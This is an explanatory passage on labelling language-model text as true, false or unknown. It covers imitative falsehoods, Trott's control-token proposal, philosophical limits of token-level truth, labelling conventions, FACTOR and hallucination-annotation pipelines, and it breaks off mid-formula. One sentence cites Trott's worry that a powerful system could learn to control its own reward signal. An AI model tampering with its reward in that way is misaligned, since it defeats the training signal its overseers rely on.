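# Training Language Models to Represent Factual Reliability at the Token Level

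## What does it mean to label a language model's words as true or false?

Truth labelling means marking text as true, false or of unknown status, so that a language model can learn from the marks as well as the words. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them. Its ordinary training includes no information about which sentences are true. Researchers have tried to add this information at every scale from a whole document to a single name or date, to steer what the model writes, catch its errors or change what it learns.

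### Why imitation copies falsehoods

A language model reads and writes tokens, each usually a word or a piece of one. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token that could come next; the software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. In pretraining, the long first stage, an algorithm adjusts the model so that it gives more probability to whatever token actually came next in a very large body of text. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) write the loss, the number that this adjustment pushes down, as

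$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\sum_i \log \hat p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\Big]$$

where $x$ is a text from the training data, $x_i$ is its $i$-th token and $\hat p$ is the model's probability.

The formula measures how closely the model's predictions match the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose that ten documents give Marie Curie's birthplace, seven of them correctly as Warsaw and three as Paris. The average loss on that token is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model gives Warsaw a probability of 70% and Paris 30%. A model that gave Warsaw 99% and Paris 1% would be more accurate about her birthplace, but its loss would be higher, at 1.39. If seven documents said Paris and three said Warsaw, training would favour the wrong city. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) reports that false continuations can become more probable than correct ones, particularly where the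 correct fact is rare or texts express it inconsistently. *PretrainRL* (2026) likewise treats the uneven frequency of facts as a primary source of hallucination, the usual word in this literature for a factual error in generated text.

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) call a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if it has high likelihood on the training data. They wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly out of superstition or misconception. Asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest version of GPT-3 repeated that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck. The best model answered truthfully 58% of the time, against 94% for a human participant, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones of the same family. These percentages matter less now than the distinction between imitative falsehoods and other errors,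 because the models are obsolete and Lin and colleagues picked many of the questions because GPT-3 failed them. GPT-3 also gave 14812 as the product of 1241 and 123, which is 152,643, but that error comes from learning the training data too poorly. A model that imitates its training data better should make fewer errors of that kind but repeat the mirror superstition more often.

Frequency may not be the only influence on the probability a model gives a statement, because true statements tend to fit together and random mistakes do not. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured the correct solution's share of the probability against every wrong solution his generator could have produced. A model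 that only copied frequencies would score 50%. Against random errors, his 86-million-parameter model reached 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for the correct solution. Against errors that all followed one consistent false rule, the share stayed between 43.5% and 48.8% at every size (it fell below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter). With a consistent false rule of another construction, the correct solution's share was 55.6%, which Krestnikov cannot explain. This is one preprint about small models and mostly about arithmetic. But Krestnikov points out that popular misconceptions resemble the consistent rule more than the random errors, so the training objective seems to offer little protection against them.

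Removing every falsehood from the training text would still leave errors of another kind. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower bound on the errors of a model whose training text contains none. They imagine a test made up half of valid statements and half of random errors, and turn the language model into a classifier for it: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Then

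$$\text{generation error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|V|/|E|$ is the number of valid statements divided by the number of erroneous ones, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model is. For birthdays the ratio is tiny, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. Birthdays also follow no pattern, so a model cannot classify the ones its training text omitted, and it must therefore generate wrong ones if it answers at all. Where 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model fresh from pretraining to err on at least 20% of birthdays. A model that always outputs "I don't know" escapes the bound, at the price of no longer modelling the text.

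OpenAI's own summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, stresses that pretraining text comes without "true/false" labels and shows the model only positive examples. InfoQ (2025), a trade publication, reports the researchers' remark that errors would be inevitable even if every statement in that text had a label. Labels can help a model avoid repeating falsehoods from its training text, but at most they can help it abstain when asked about facts it never had a chance to learn.

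### Trott's proposal

In 2024 Oleg Trott posted *Recursion in AI is scary. But let's talk solutions* on the internet forum LessWrong. One of the two problems he addressed was that much of the internet is wrong, so nobody can trust a model trained on it. He proposed that people label some internet text "true" and some "false", with everything else labeled "unknown". The model trains on the text together with the labels. During generation, the software holds the label at "true", which Trott called clamping, and the model continues as it would continue text labeled "true". He expected models to get better at connecting labels with text as they grew more capable.

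If annotators checked only two of the ten Curie documents, marking one Warsaw document "true" and one Paris document "false", the model would learn from the other eight what follows an "unknown" label. That learning would have to carry over when the software switched the label to "true". For a fact that no annotator had checked, the model would need to infer what distinguishes true passages from labelled text on other subjects, and then apply it to that fact. The whole proposal depends on this generalization, and Trott reported no experiment on it.

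In later comments on LessWrong, Brendan Long found it implausible that anyone could produce perfectly labelled data in the quantities that training requires. Trott, in *All of Oleg Trott's Comments + Replies*, answered that he wanted labels on only some of the text, "Just enough to teach the model the concept of right and wrong." He was making the large assumption that the learning algorithm would be about as data-efficient as a person. Long accepted that he had misread the idea and called it good in general, but objected that individual tokens don't have truth values. Trott replied that they don't need to, because a special token could stand before each paragraph or sentence and mark it as true, false, unknown or perhaps mixed. During generation, the software would insert the "true" token in the prompt and again at every paragraph break. This proposal labels whole sentences or paragraphs,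 so it leaves open what a label on anything smaller would mean.

Nathan Helm-Burger read the proposal more broadly, as labelling "the source and epistemic status of all training data", and expected it to help a lot but not to solve the problem completely. He also sketched an experiment in which a program would sort a modest web corpus into nested clusters of similar documents. A language model would read a sample from each cluster and write a description of the cluster, including an estimate of its factual validity. The new model would receive these descriptions as context during training, without having to predict them. Nobody would need to check individual claims, but every document in a cluster would share one estimate.

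Helm-Burger thought he had seen the idea before, and later remembered that it came from conversations with other AI researchers. Trott at first guessed that others had already thought of something so simple, but when nobody could supply a link, it seemed new to him. Researchers already knew the general method, which they called conditional training.

A comment by the user johnswentworth on a related proposal by Trott points to a limit of annotation, which can't supply correct text where none exists. Most online text about the proof that there are infinitely many primes is correct, so a model that imitates it will usually do well. But nobody knows how to build a working fusion power plant, so any blueprint for one online is fictional or wrong, and an annotator could mark them all "false" but would have none to mark "true".

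### Three uses of a truth label

Trott's scheme is one of three ways to use the same mark. The sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and died in 1936" contains two factual errors, since she was born in Warsaw and died in 1934.

The label can be an *input*. A control token meaning "false", or "mixed" if the scheme allows it, comes before the sentence in the training text, and the model learns to predict each word given that token and the words before it. In the loss above, $\hat p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$ becomes $\hat p(x_i \mid c, x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$, where $c$ is the label. The model still learns to write "Paris", but only after the "false" token. Whoever runs the model can then choose the label, and is responsible for choosing well, because the model can produce falsehoods on request as easily as truths.

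The label can also be an *output*. A detector reads the sentence and gives each token a score for being part of a factual error, ideally high on "Paris" and "1936" and low elsewhere. Training compares these scores with annotators' marks. Labels for longer units work the same way. Lin and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3 on about 22,000 question-and-answer pairs to classify whole answers as true or false, and it matched human verdicts 90–96% of the time on answers from models it had not trained on. A detector doesn't change the text, so somebody has to decide how to use its scores. It could label the documents that annotators haven't reached, which would ease Long's worry about quantity but pass the detector's mistakes on to any model trained on those labels.

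Finally, the label can act as a *weight or reward*. A weight multiplies each token's term in the loss. If "Paris" and "1936" have a weight of zero, the model still uses them as context for later words but isn't trained to produce them. A negative weight would make them less probable. A reward applies to text that the model has written itself. A person or a detector judges each sentence, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) makes highly rated sentences more probable. In both cases, the label is used only during training, so users can't set it afterwards. Trott put the label in the input because he wanted to avoid rewards. He feared that a powerful system would learn to control its own reward signal, like a rat that presses a lever for days because the lever stimulates its brain.

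### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector gives the five checkable spans of the Curie sentence these scores (a span is a run of consecutive tokens, here a place, a date or a field):

| Span | Status | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Paris | error | 0.9 |
| 1867 | correct | 0.6 |
| 1936 | error | 0.4 |
| 1903 | correct | 0.2 |
| Physics | correct | 0.1 |

To act on the scores, someone must pick a threshold. At 0.5, the detector flags "Paris" and "1867". Recall is the share of errors that it flags, which is one of two, or 0.5. The false positive rate is the share of correct items that it flags, which is one of three, or 0.33. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 adds "1936", which raises recall to 1 without changing the false positive rate. Lowering it to 0.15 also adds "1903", which raises the false positive rate to 0.67. Because both numbers depend on the threshold, recall is hard to interpret without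 the false positive rate at the same threshold.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen correct item. It does not depend on a threshold. The table has six such pairs. "Paris" outscores all three correct spans and "1936" outscores two of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC would be 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0.5 for random scores.

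A detector with a good AUC can still raise many false alarms, because errors are usually rare. In a text of 10,000 tokens of which 200 are wrong, a detector with a recall of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.1 finds 140 of the errors but also flags 980 correct tokens, so only one flag in eight is right. Accuracy is a poor measure of this problem, since a detector that flagged nothing would be 98% accurate on the same text.

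## Can a single token be true or false?

Brendan Long's objection to Trott, that individual tokens don't have truth values, is also the usual view in philosophy. Aristotle wrote in *On Interpretation* that isolated words such as "man" and "white" are "not yet either true or false". He gave the example of "goat-stag", which has a meaning but isn't true or false until someone adds "is" or "is not". Some whole sentences, such as prayers, have no truth value either.

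### Truth belongs to claims

Philosophers call whatever is true or false in its own right a "truth-bearer", and propositions are the leading candidate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositions* defines them as things that several people can believe and that are the primary bearers of truth and falsity. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw" and its Polish translation express the same proposition in different words. In the third century BC, the Stoics similarly held that only the meaning of a declarative sentence, not its words, was properly true or false.

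In 1884, the German logician Gottlob Frege promised "never to ask for the meaning of a word in isolation". Stainton, in *The Context Principle*, separates three readings of this rule. As a method, it means studying a word by looking at what it contributes to sentences. As a theory of where meaning comes from, it holds that words mean something only because of their role in sentences. As psychology, it holds that people can understand a word only within a sentence. The second reading bears most directly on truth labels. Michael Dummett defended it by arguing that a sentence is the smallest unit with which anyone can assert, ask or order anything. If he is right, the word "Paris" by itself is not an assertion and can only contribute to a false one.

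It is hard to say how much any one word contributes to a sentence's falsity. Stainton defines a word's meaning as the meaning of the sentence minus the meanings of the other words and the structure, but falsity can't be divided among words this way. "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867" becomes true if "Warsaw" replaces "Paris", if the composer "Charles Koechlin" replaces "Marie Curie", or if "not" is inserted after "was". An annotator who marks "Paris" has assumed that the sentence is about Marie Curie and that her birthplace is the part to correct. This assumption is reasonable, but it comes from the annotator's sense of the topic.

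Stainton also objects to Dummett's argument. People often assert things with single words or phrases, as when someone holds up a letter and says "From Spain". Language models do the same. Asked where Marie Curie was born, a model might answer "Paris", which is false even if it is only one token long. But the same token would be a true answer if the question were where she studied. The first question and the token together express a false claim. A truth label on a token therefore has to be shorthand for some relation between the token and a claim, and annotators can choose from several such relations.

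### Four ways to label a false sentence

Suppose that each word of "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867" is one token. Under a *whole-claim* convention, the annotator gives every token the verdict for the whole claim, so all eight are labeled "false", including the correct year. The annotator could label the year "true" by splitting the sentence into a claim about the place and a claim about the date, but then "Marie Curie was born" would belong to one false claim and one true one. Claim-checking systems such as FActScore and SAFE avoid this conflict by rewriting the text as separate short claims, which no longer line up with the original tokens. *MUCH* (2025), a benchmark for detecting false claims in several languages, instead cuts the text into consecutive pieces and treats each piece as a claim. One of its examples is a wrong price that covers four tokens: "$", "1", ",", and "699".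 It is hard to say whether the comma is false, and *MUCH* labels claims rather than tokens partly to avoid imposing an answer on later researchers.

A *wrong-entity* convention labels only entities, such as names, places and dates. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) used it in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, giving each token the label of the entity that contains it. In "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867", "Paris" is false, and "Marie Curie" and "1867" are correct. They chose entities because a system can check an entity as soon as it appears, whereas a claim may need the rest of the sentence, and because false claims usually contain an invented or misused entity. It was still sometimes unclear which tokens to mark. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, so their training method lets one high-scoring token stand for the whole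 span. In a legal text, their annotation system also marked "at his residence in San Diego", an invented detail that is hardly an entity.

Under a *smallest-edit* convention, the annotator finds the shortest correction that makes the claim true and marks the words it replaces. In the Curie sentence, this is again "Paris". The convention needs extra rules because inserting "not" is just as short and leaves no existing word to mark. A *first-token* convention marks the first token after which the claim can no longer be true. "Marie Curie was born in" can still begin a true sentence, so the mark again goes on "Paris".

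The last three conventions agree here, but they can come apart completely where the error lies in a relation. Pierre Curie was Marie Curie's husband:

| Convention | "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867" | "Marie Curie was the sister of Pierre Curie" |
|---|---|---|
| Whole claim | all eight words | all eight words |
| Wrong entity | Paris | nothing |
| Smallest edit | Paris | sister |
| First token | Paris | Pierre |

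In "Marie Curie was the sister of Pierre Curie", both people are real and correctly named, so an annotator who checks entities would mark nothing unless the instructions count a misused entity as an error. The shortest correction changes "sister" to "wife", but the sentence becomes false only at "Pierre", because "Marie Curie was the sister of" could have continued with Bronisława Dłuska, who was her sister.

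Annotators tend to mark more text than any of the narrow conventions require. *Enoki* (2026) reports that they often mark a phrase that contains the error, along with harmless words around it, and describes such annotation as partly intuitive. In RAGTruth, a collection of model-written answers, annotators marked whatever contradicts a supplied source or has no basis in it. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) counts 13,277 error spans in RAGTruth. Their median length is five tokens, and only 10.5% are a single token long. The probability that a token is part of an error is 0.902 if the previous token is part of one and 0.006 if the previous token is correct. The labelling convention must account for some of this continuity, since annotators who marked only the first token of each error would almost never mark two in a row.

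*First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones* (2025) found that the first token in a RAGTruth hallucination span differs from the tokens after it. This gives some support to treating the first token separately, since later tokens may only complete a mistake the model has already made. But the result depends on the annotators marking the span boundaries accurately. If an annotator marks "in Paris", the first token is "in", even though the mistake may be "Paris".

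### Truth relative to the tokens so far

Taken strictly, the first-token convention hardly ever marks anything before the end of a sentence. After "Marie Curie was born in Paris", a model could still write ", or so some people assume", and the finished sentence would be true. Truth has become unlikely at "Paris" but not impossible, which suggests replacing the yes-or-no test with a probability. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the claim will be true when finished, given the first $t$ tokens and the model's likely continuations:

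$$V_t = \sum_{y} p(y \mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\; T(x_1,\dots,x_t,y)$$

The sum covers every way $y$ of finishing the claim. $p$ is the model's probability of writing that continuation, and $T$ is 1 if the finished claim is true of the world and 0 if it is false. The following numbers are invented. Model A usually gives Curie's birthplace correctly and model B usually gets it wrong:

| Token | $V_t$, model A | $V_t$, model B |
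|---|---|---|
| Marie | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Curie | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| was | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| born | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| in | 0.73 | 0.13 |
| Paris | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| in | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1867 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| full stop | 0 | 0 |

$V_t$ before a token is the average of its possible values after it, weighted by the model's probabilities. Suppose that after "born in" both models write either "Warsaw" or "Paris". $V_t$ is 0.96 after "Warsaw", because the model might still get the year wrong, and 0.04 after "Paris". Model A writes "Warsaw" 75% of the time, so its $V_t$ before the city is 0.75 × 0.96 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.73. Model B writes "Warsaw" only 10% of the time, which gives 0.13. Because $V_t$ is an average, a token can lower it only if the model could have written another that raised it.

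For model A, $V_t$ falls sharply at "Paris". For model B, it falls sharply at "born", from 0.78 to 0.15, although nothing is wrong with that word. Once model B has begun to state Curie's birthplace, it will probably state it wrongly, so "Paris" makes little difference. $V_t$ therefore locates the point at which a particular model becomes likely to produce a false statement, which need not be the word an editor would correct. $V_t$ also depends on the facts. If Curie had been born in Paris and the models' probabilities stayed the same, the values after "born in" would be 0.27 for model A and 0.87 for model B.

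Because of this dependence, labels computed from one model's continuations would not be exactly right for another model, or for the same model after training changed its probabilities. Entity and smallest-edit labels don't have this problem, because "Paris" is the wrong city whichever model wrote it.

$V_t$ also separates how likely the sentence is to be true from how much the current token changed that likelihood, which a single label on a token combines. At "1867" its value is only 0.02, although the year is correct, because the sentence was already almost certain to be false. The *change* in $V_t$ at "1867" is zero, because the year added no error. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) makes a comparable distinction for the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It judges each step, separately tracks the state of everything written so far, and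 reports that each influences the other. The whole-claim convention corresponds to copying the final value of $V_t$ back onto every token. A detector that reads from left to right can't reproduce such a label at "Marie", since many true sentences begin with the same token. It can at best estimate $V_t$ there.

There are too many continuations to compute the sum exactly, but a program could estimate it by sampling some and checking each one. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains factual errors using a simpler quantity, a verifier's score for the claim that the tokens so far imply. The score drops to about zero when the model happens to sample a token that takes the text off a factually supported path. This score is equivalent to $V_t$ for a finished claim, but for an unfinished one such as "Marie Curie was born in", it is unclear what claim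 the verifier should score.

*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) does sample continuations, but it doesn't check facts. The method cuts off a worked answer partway through, has the model write the rest again, and records whether it reaches the same final answer. Correct answers recur more often than wrong ones, so the test can help choose between answers. But it measures stability, so a consistently mistaken model would pass. Model B, for example, would write "Paris" again nine times in ten.

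### FACTOR: true sentences with false twins

Muhlgay, Ram and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Benchmarks for Factuality Evaluation of Language Models*, came close to measuring $V_t$ by hand at one point in a sentence. Their main purpose was a benchmark called FACTOR, which tests whether a model finds a true sentence likelier than false variants of it. They took one sentence from each document in a corpus and treated it as true. They then had InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, write versions that contradict it. One original sentence, about a man named Donne, was "After completing his term, he became Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu in 1985." The edits to it illustrate the five types of error:

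| Type of error | Edit |
|---|---|
| Entity | "Chief Justice of Nauru and Tuvalu" becomes "the Queen's Representative to the Cook Islands" |
| Predicate | "became" becomes "declined the position of" |
| Circumstance | "1985" becomes "1987" |
| Coreference | "his" and "he" become "her" and "she" |
| Link | "After" becomes "Before" |

Automatic filters removed versions that did not contradict the original or read badly, and three false completions went into each test item. A model passes an item if the true completion $c^+$ has the highest average log-probability per token:

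$$c^{+} = \underset{c}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; \frac{\log p(c \mid u)}{|c|}$$

where $u$ is the preceding text and $|c|$ is the length of the completion in tokens. Guessing would pass 25% of items. The best of the models that Muhlgay and colleagues tested, all obsolete now, passed 58.0% on Wikipedia and 68.1% on news. They suggest that news may be easier because an article's earlier text helps identify the right completion.

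In a manual check of the Wikipedia items, 97.6% of the false completions contradicted the original, and their average edit distance from it was only 2.3. About one in eight was internally inconsistent, for example by dating a divorce before the wedding, so a model could reject it without knowing the fact.

FACTOR compares whole completions, so no one has to decide which token is false. This helps with the edit from "After" to "Before". The smallest-edit convention would mark "Before", but $V_t$ need not fall there, because "Before completing his term, he" could still begin a true sentence.

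To see whether the test predicts what models write freely, Muhlgay and colleagues gave GPT-J 6B and OPT-66B the text up to the point where the true and false versions diverge. For the change from "became" to "declined", that text ended with "After completing his term, he". Each model wrote three continuations per item, 1,200 in all. After discarding 14.5% of them, the researchers judged whether each remaining continuation was true, false or neutral about the one fact the edit had changed. The two models predicted Wikipedia text about equally well, but OPT-66B had the higher FACTOR score, 57.7% against 53.5%.

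Most continuations were neutral (59.5% for GPT-J 6B and 54.3% for OPT-66B). Of the rest, 24.8% were true for GPT-J 6B and 38.8% for OPT-66B, so the model with the better FACTOR score also wrote more accurately. Only 4.6% of OPT-66B's relevant continuations were true where it had given the false version a higher probability than the true one, compared with 46.6% where it had preferred the true version. FACTOR scores therefore help predict how accurately a model writes freely, at least for these two models. But even where OPT-66B had preferred the true version, it wrote something false more often than something true, presumably because a model writing freely can produce many falsehoods besides the one that InstructGPT had written.

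These percentages are rough estimates of $V_t$ at the point of divergence, restricted to continuations that address the fact. The restriction matters because many continuations are neutral. Without it, $V_t$ would refer to whatever claim the model eventually makes, and a model could raise it by changing the subject.

### Cases that need a label on the sentence

Negating a claim reverses its label without changing its names or dates. Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, so "Marie Curie was not born in Warsaw" is false and "Marie Curie was not born in Paris" is true. A detector that only checks whether the place matches the person would mislabel both sentences. Labeling the whole sentence handles both cases, as well as false relations between real people.

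Reported speech puts one claim inside another. "A pupil wrote that Marie Curie was born in Paris" is true if the pupil wrote it. On the standard analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a report of a belief is true if the person stands in the right relation to the proposition, whether or not the proposition is true. If the pupil did write it, "Paris" is part of both a true report and a false claim. The sentence should then be labeled "true", and an annotator who also wants to mark the pupil's mistake needs a second label on the inner claim.

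Philosophers disagree about sentences that name or describe something that doesn't exist, such as "Marie Curie's Nobel Prize in Mathematics hung in her study". The encyclopedia article *Sense and reference* explains that, for Frege, a sentence with a name that refers to nothing has no truth value. Bertrand Russell analysed "The king of France is bald" as including the claim that there is exactly one king of France, which makes the sentence false. Anyone who wants to catch invented prizes, people and citations will in practice treat such sentences as false, as Russell did, and Obeso and colleagues do label invented entities as errors. Questions and orders make no claims under any theory. Trott's scheme would presumably label them "unknown", along with claims that nobody has checked, although checking could never make a question true.

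A hedged claim is partly a claim about evidence. "Marie Curie may have been born in Paris" is fair from someone who knows only that she worked there, but misleading from someone who has seen her birth record. An annotator can therefore label the sentence only against a stated body of evidence. "There is a 70% chance that she was born in Paris" is even harder to label, because one birthplace can't show that 70% was wrong. A checker would have to collect many claims that were given a 70% chance and see whether about 70% of them are true. A model that hedged every sentence could also achieve a high $V_t$ while telling its readers very little.

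### Cases that need a label on the document

The sentence "Reagan is president" was true in 1984 and is false now. Philosophers dispute whether one proposition changed its truth value or the sentence expresses different propositions at different times (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Either way, an annotator needs the date of writing, which is usually a property of the whole document. For "it is raining", the annotator also needs the place. Predictions are also hard to label. Aristotle thought that a statement about tomorrow's sea battle may be more likely than its denial without yet being true or false. An annotator could label such a statement "unknown" and revise the label after the event.

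A fictional sentence often contains no sign that it is fiction. "Marie Curie was born in Paris" could appear in a novel whose author changed her birthplace on purpose. The sentence is false as a statement about the scientist, but the novelist isn't asserting it, and it is correct within the story. The title page may be the only place that shows which reading applies, so the document needs a label such as "fiction". Marking every invented sentence "false" would fail to distinguish novels from inaccurate encyclopedias.

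A passage can also mislead when every sentence in it is true. For example, a passage might read, "Marie Curie studied in Paris. She lived there for most of her life. Both her daughters were born there." $V_t$ could stay close to 1 throughout, yet a reader who knows nothing else about her may conclude that she was French by birth, because the passage doesn't mention that she was born in Warsaw. No token or sentence is false, so an annotator could record the problem only by judging the passage as a whole.

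## How is text annotated for factual accuracy, and how good are the labels?

To annotate a text for factual accuracy, a labeller finds the words that state something checkable and then decides whether they are right. People did both steps in early datasets. Language models now do much of this work, because checking long texts detail by detail is slow and often needs expert knowledge. Mistakes in the two steps damage the labels in different ways.

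### Marking errors by hand

Span annotation grew out of research on automatic summarization, where annotators can compare a summary with the original article and mark anything the article doesn't support as an error. RAGTruth's annotators applied the same rule to model-written answers. The rule saves annotators from looking anything up, but the resulting labels show whether the source supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. If an article about Marie Curie omits her year of birth, the annotator should mark "1867" in the summary even though it is correct. If the article wrongly says she was born in Paris, the annotator should leave "Paris" unmarked.

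Another approach is to plant errors in text written by people. In the datasets HADES and CLIFF, a model changed some of the words, so the researchers know where the changes are. Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, argue that such errors can be unrealistic because they reflect the limits of the model that made them.

When a model writes from memory, annotators have no source article to check its text against and must find evidence elsewhere. For *SelfCheckGPT* (2023), Manakul, Liusie and Gales had GPT-3 write Wikipedia-style passages about 238 subjects, chosen from those with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. Annotators then labelled each sentence as accurate, slightly inaccurate or badly inaccurate. *Citation-Enhanced Generation for LLM-based Chatbots* (2024), which reused the data, reports that 516 of the 1,908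 sentences were accurate and 1,392 (73%) were inaccurate. It merged the two inaccurate grades, as other studies had done, so a sentence with one wrong year has the same label as a sentence that is wrong throughout. Two annotators labelled only 201 of the sentences, so most of the labels depend on one person's judgment.

Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition on finding hallucinated spans in 14 languages, kept annotators' disagreements in its data. *UCSC at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), a report by one of the competing teams, explains that a span has a "hard" label if more than half of the annotators marked it and a "soft" label if at least one did. For example, suppose two annotators mark "Paris" in "Marie Curie was born in Paris" and a third marks "in Paris". The hard label covers only "Paris", while the soft labels record that all the annotators marked "Paris" and a third of them marked "in".

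The competition scored a detector's soft predictions by their correlation with the annotators' proportions. For hard labels, it used the overlap between the characters $P$ that the detector marked and the characters $G$ that the annotators marked. *keepitsimple at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025), by another team, gives the formula:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|P \cap G|}{|P \cup G|}$$

If a detector marked "in Paris" where the hard label is "Paris", the two spans would share five of eight characters (counting the space), for a score of 0.63. The detector would have found the error but lost more than a third of the score because its span began three characters early. A low overlap score can therefore mean either that a detector missed errors or that it drew their boundaries differently.

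### Splitting text into claims

FActScore and SAFE first use a language model to rewrite a long answer as a list of short claims, each with one piece of information. They then retrieve evidence for each claim, and a language model decides whether the evidence supports it. FActScore checks the claims against a trusted reference source and reports the share that the source supports.

Take again the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867, shared the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1903 and died in 1936." A model might split it into five claims:

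| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Marie Curie was born in Paris. | false |
| Marie Curie was born in 1867. | true |
| Marie Curie shared the Nobel Prize in Physics. | true |
| Marie Curie shared a Nobel Prize in 1903. | true |
| Marie Curie died in 1936. | false |

The score is three out of five, or 60%. The last claim takes its subject from the beginning of the sentence and its verb and date from the end, so no run of consecutive tokens in the original matches it. The rewriting may also change words, such as by replacing "she" with a name, and then even searching for the separate pieces can fail. A program may therefore be unable to tell which tokens to mark, even when the verdicts are accurate.

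The method is also expensive. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can be split into tens of claims, each needing several searches and several language model calls.

To build the HalluEntity dataset, Yeh and colleagues took ChatGPT biographies whose FActScore claims were already labeled true or false, and matched each label to the words it concerned in the original text. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", the claim about the date is true and the claim about the place is false, so "March 9, 1941" is labeled correct and "Ramos Mejia" is labeled an error. GPT-4o did the initial matching after seeing two examples that the researchers had annotated by hand, and the researchers then checked and corrected its output.

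HalluEntity contains 157 biographies, cut into 18,785 units that average 1.63 words, and 15% of the units are false. Yeh and colleagues call every unit an entity, including neutral words such as "he" and "on", which always count as correct. The error rate is therefore higher among informative words, at 36.2% for numbers and 30.9% for proper nouns, compared with 11.7% for prepositions. It also rises from 9% in the first six words of a sentence to 36% in the last six, perhaps because sentences in a biography tend to begin with the person and end with the details. These rates are for an old model, but they show that the share of false entities depends heavily on what counts as an entity.

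### Labelling entities with a web search

Obeso and colleagues had a language model mark entities directly in the original text, which avoided rewriting it. They needed long answers with many errors, so they started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 questions that call for detailed factual answers, and built a set about ten times as large. The new questions cover specialized topics, biographies, research literature with citations, and landmark court cases. They also asked for as many names, numbers and dates as possible, to give the models more chances to be wrong. Five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B, wrote the answers.

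Claude 4 Sonnet, which could search the web, then annotated each answer. It was instructed to copy out the shortest span containing each person, organization, place, date, quantity or citation, search for evidence, and label the span "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". An entity had to be real and correct in its sentence, so "Paris" would fail as Curie's birthplace. Claude was also told to ignore small technicalities and look for things the answering model had clearly made up.

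Claude was instructed to choose "Insufficient Information" whenever it could not confirm an obscure detail, and Obeso and colleagues counted that label as an error. A true fact that Claude's searches don't confirm is therefore counted as an error, just as an invented one is. Trott's "unknown" label would suit such cases better, but it would leave many of the most doubtful entities labeled neither correct nor incorrect.

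The annotating model can also invent spans that aren't in the answer. For example, it might return the claim that Accel Partners had invested $5 million in Facebook, and mark the figure as wrong, when the answer never mentioned Accel Partners. A program therefore searches the original answer for each returned span and discards any that don't match word for word. This removes invented spans but doesn't check whether the labels on the real ones are correct.

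Every token outside the marked entities counts as correct. The median span in a sample of the annotations is five tokens long, the same as in RAGTruth. Some spans are much longer, such as "never ratified by the U.S. Senate due to opposition from Senator Henry Jackson", where the senator is real but the statement about him may be false.

Obeso and colleagues checked the labels by having a person verify 50 of the marked spans without seeing Claude's verdicts. The person and Claude agreed on 84%. With so few spans, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 92%. It is also hard to tell how much of the disagreement is due to Claude's errors without knowing how often two people would agree on the same spans. The person checked only spans that Claude had marked, so the test could not reveal errors that Claude had left unmarked.

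A second test addressed this by planting errors. A language model rewrote Wikipedia passages in a conversational style so that Claude couldn't just recognize the text. A model then inserted subtle mistakes, such as wrong dates and misattributed quotations, and the researchers recorded where each one was. The annotation system found 729 of the 904 errors planted in 100 passages (80.6%). It also wrongly flagged as errors 15.8% of the unchanged entities it marked.

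All 175 planted errors that Claude missed were in text it hadn't marked as an entity; it never marked a planted error and then labelled it "Supported". Unmarked tokens count as correct, so these errors are labelled correct in the training data. Obeso and colleagues reduce the harm by giving tokens outside the marked entities a tenth of the weight in training. The false flags were correct entities that Claude marked and then judged too harshly, and their tokens have full weight.

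Real errors may be harder to label than planted ones. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that facts from Wikipedia are probably easier to verify than what a model writes freely, so the system may do worse in practice. They also tested their detectors on 224 answers using labels from Claude Opus 4, a stronger model than Claude 4 Sonnet, as the standard. The detectors' AUC was only about 0.01 higher than with Sonnet's labels. This suggests that the labels don't depend much on which of the two models produced them, but related models with the same instructions may make the same mistakes.

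### How many "false" labels are wrong?

The share of flagged entities that are actually wrong, called precision, can be low when errors are rare, for annotators as for detectors. If $\pi$ is the share of entities that are wrong, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false positive rate, then

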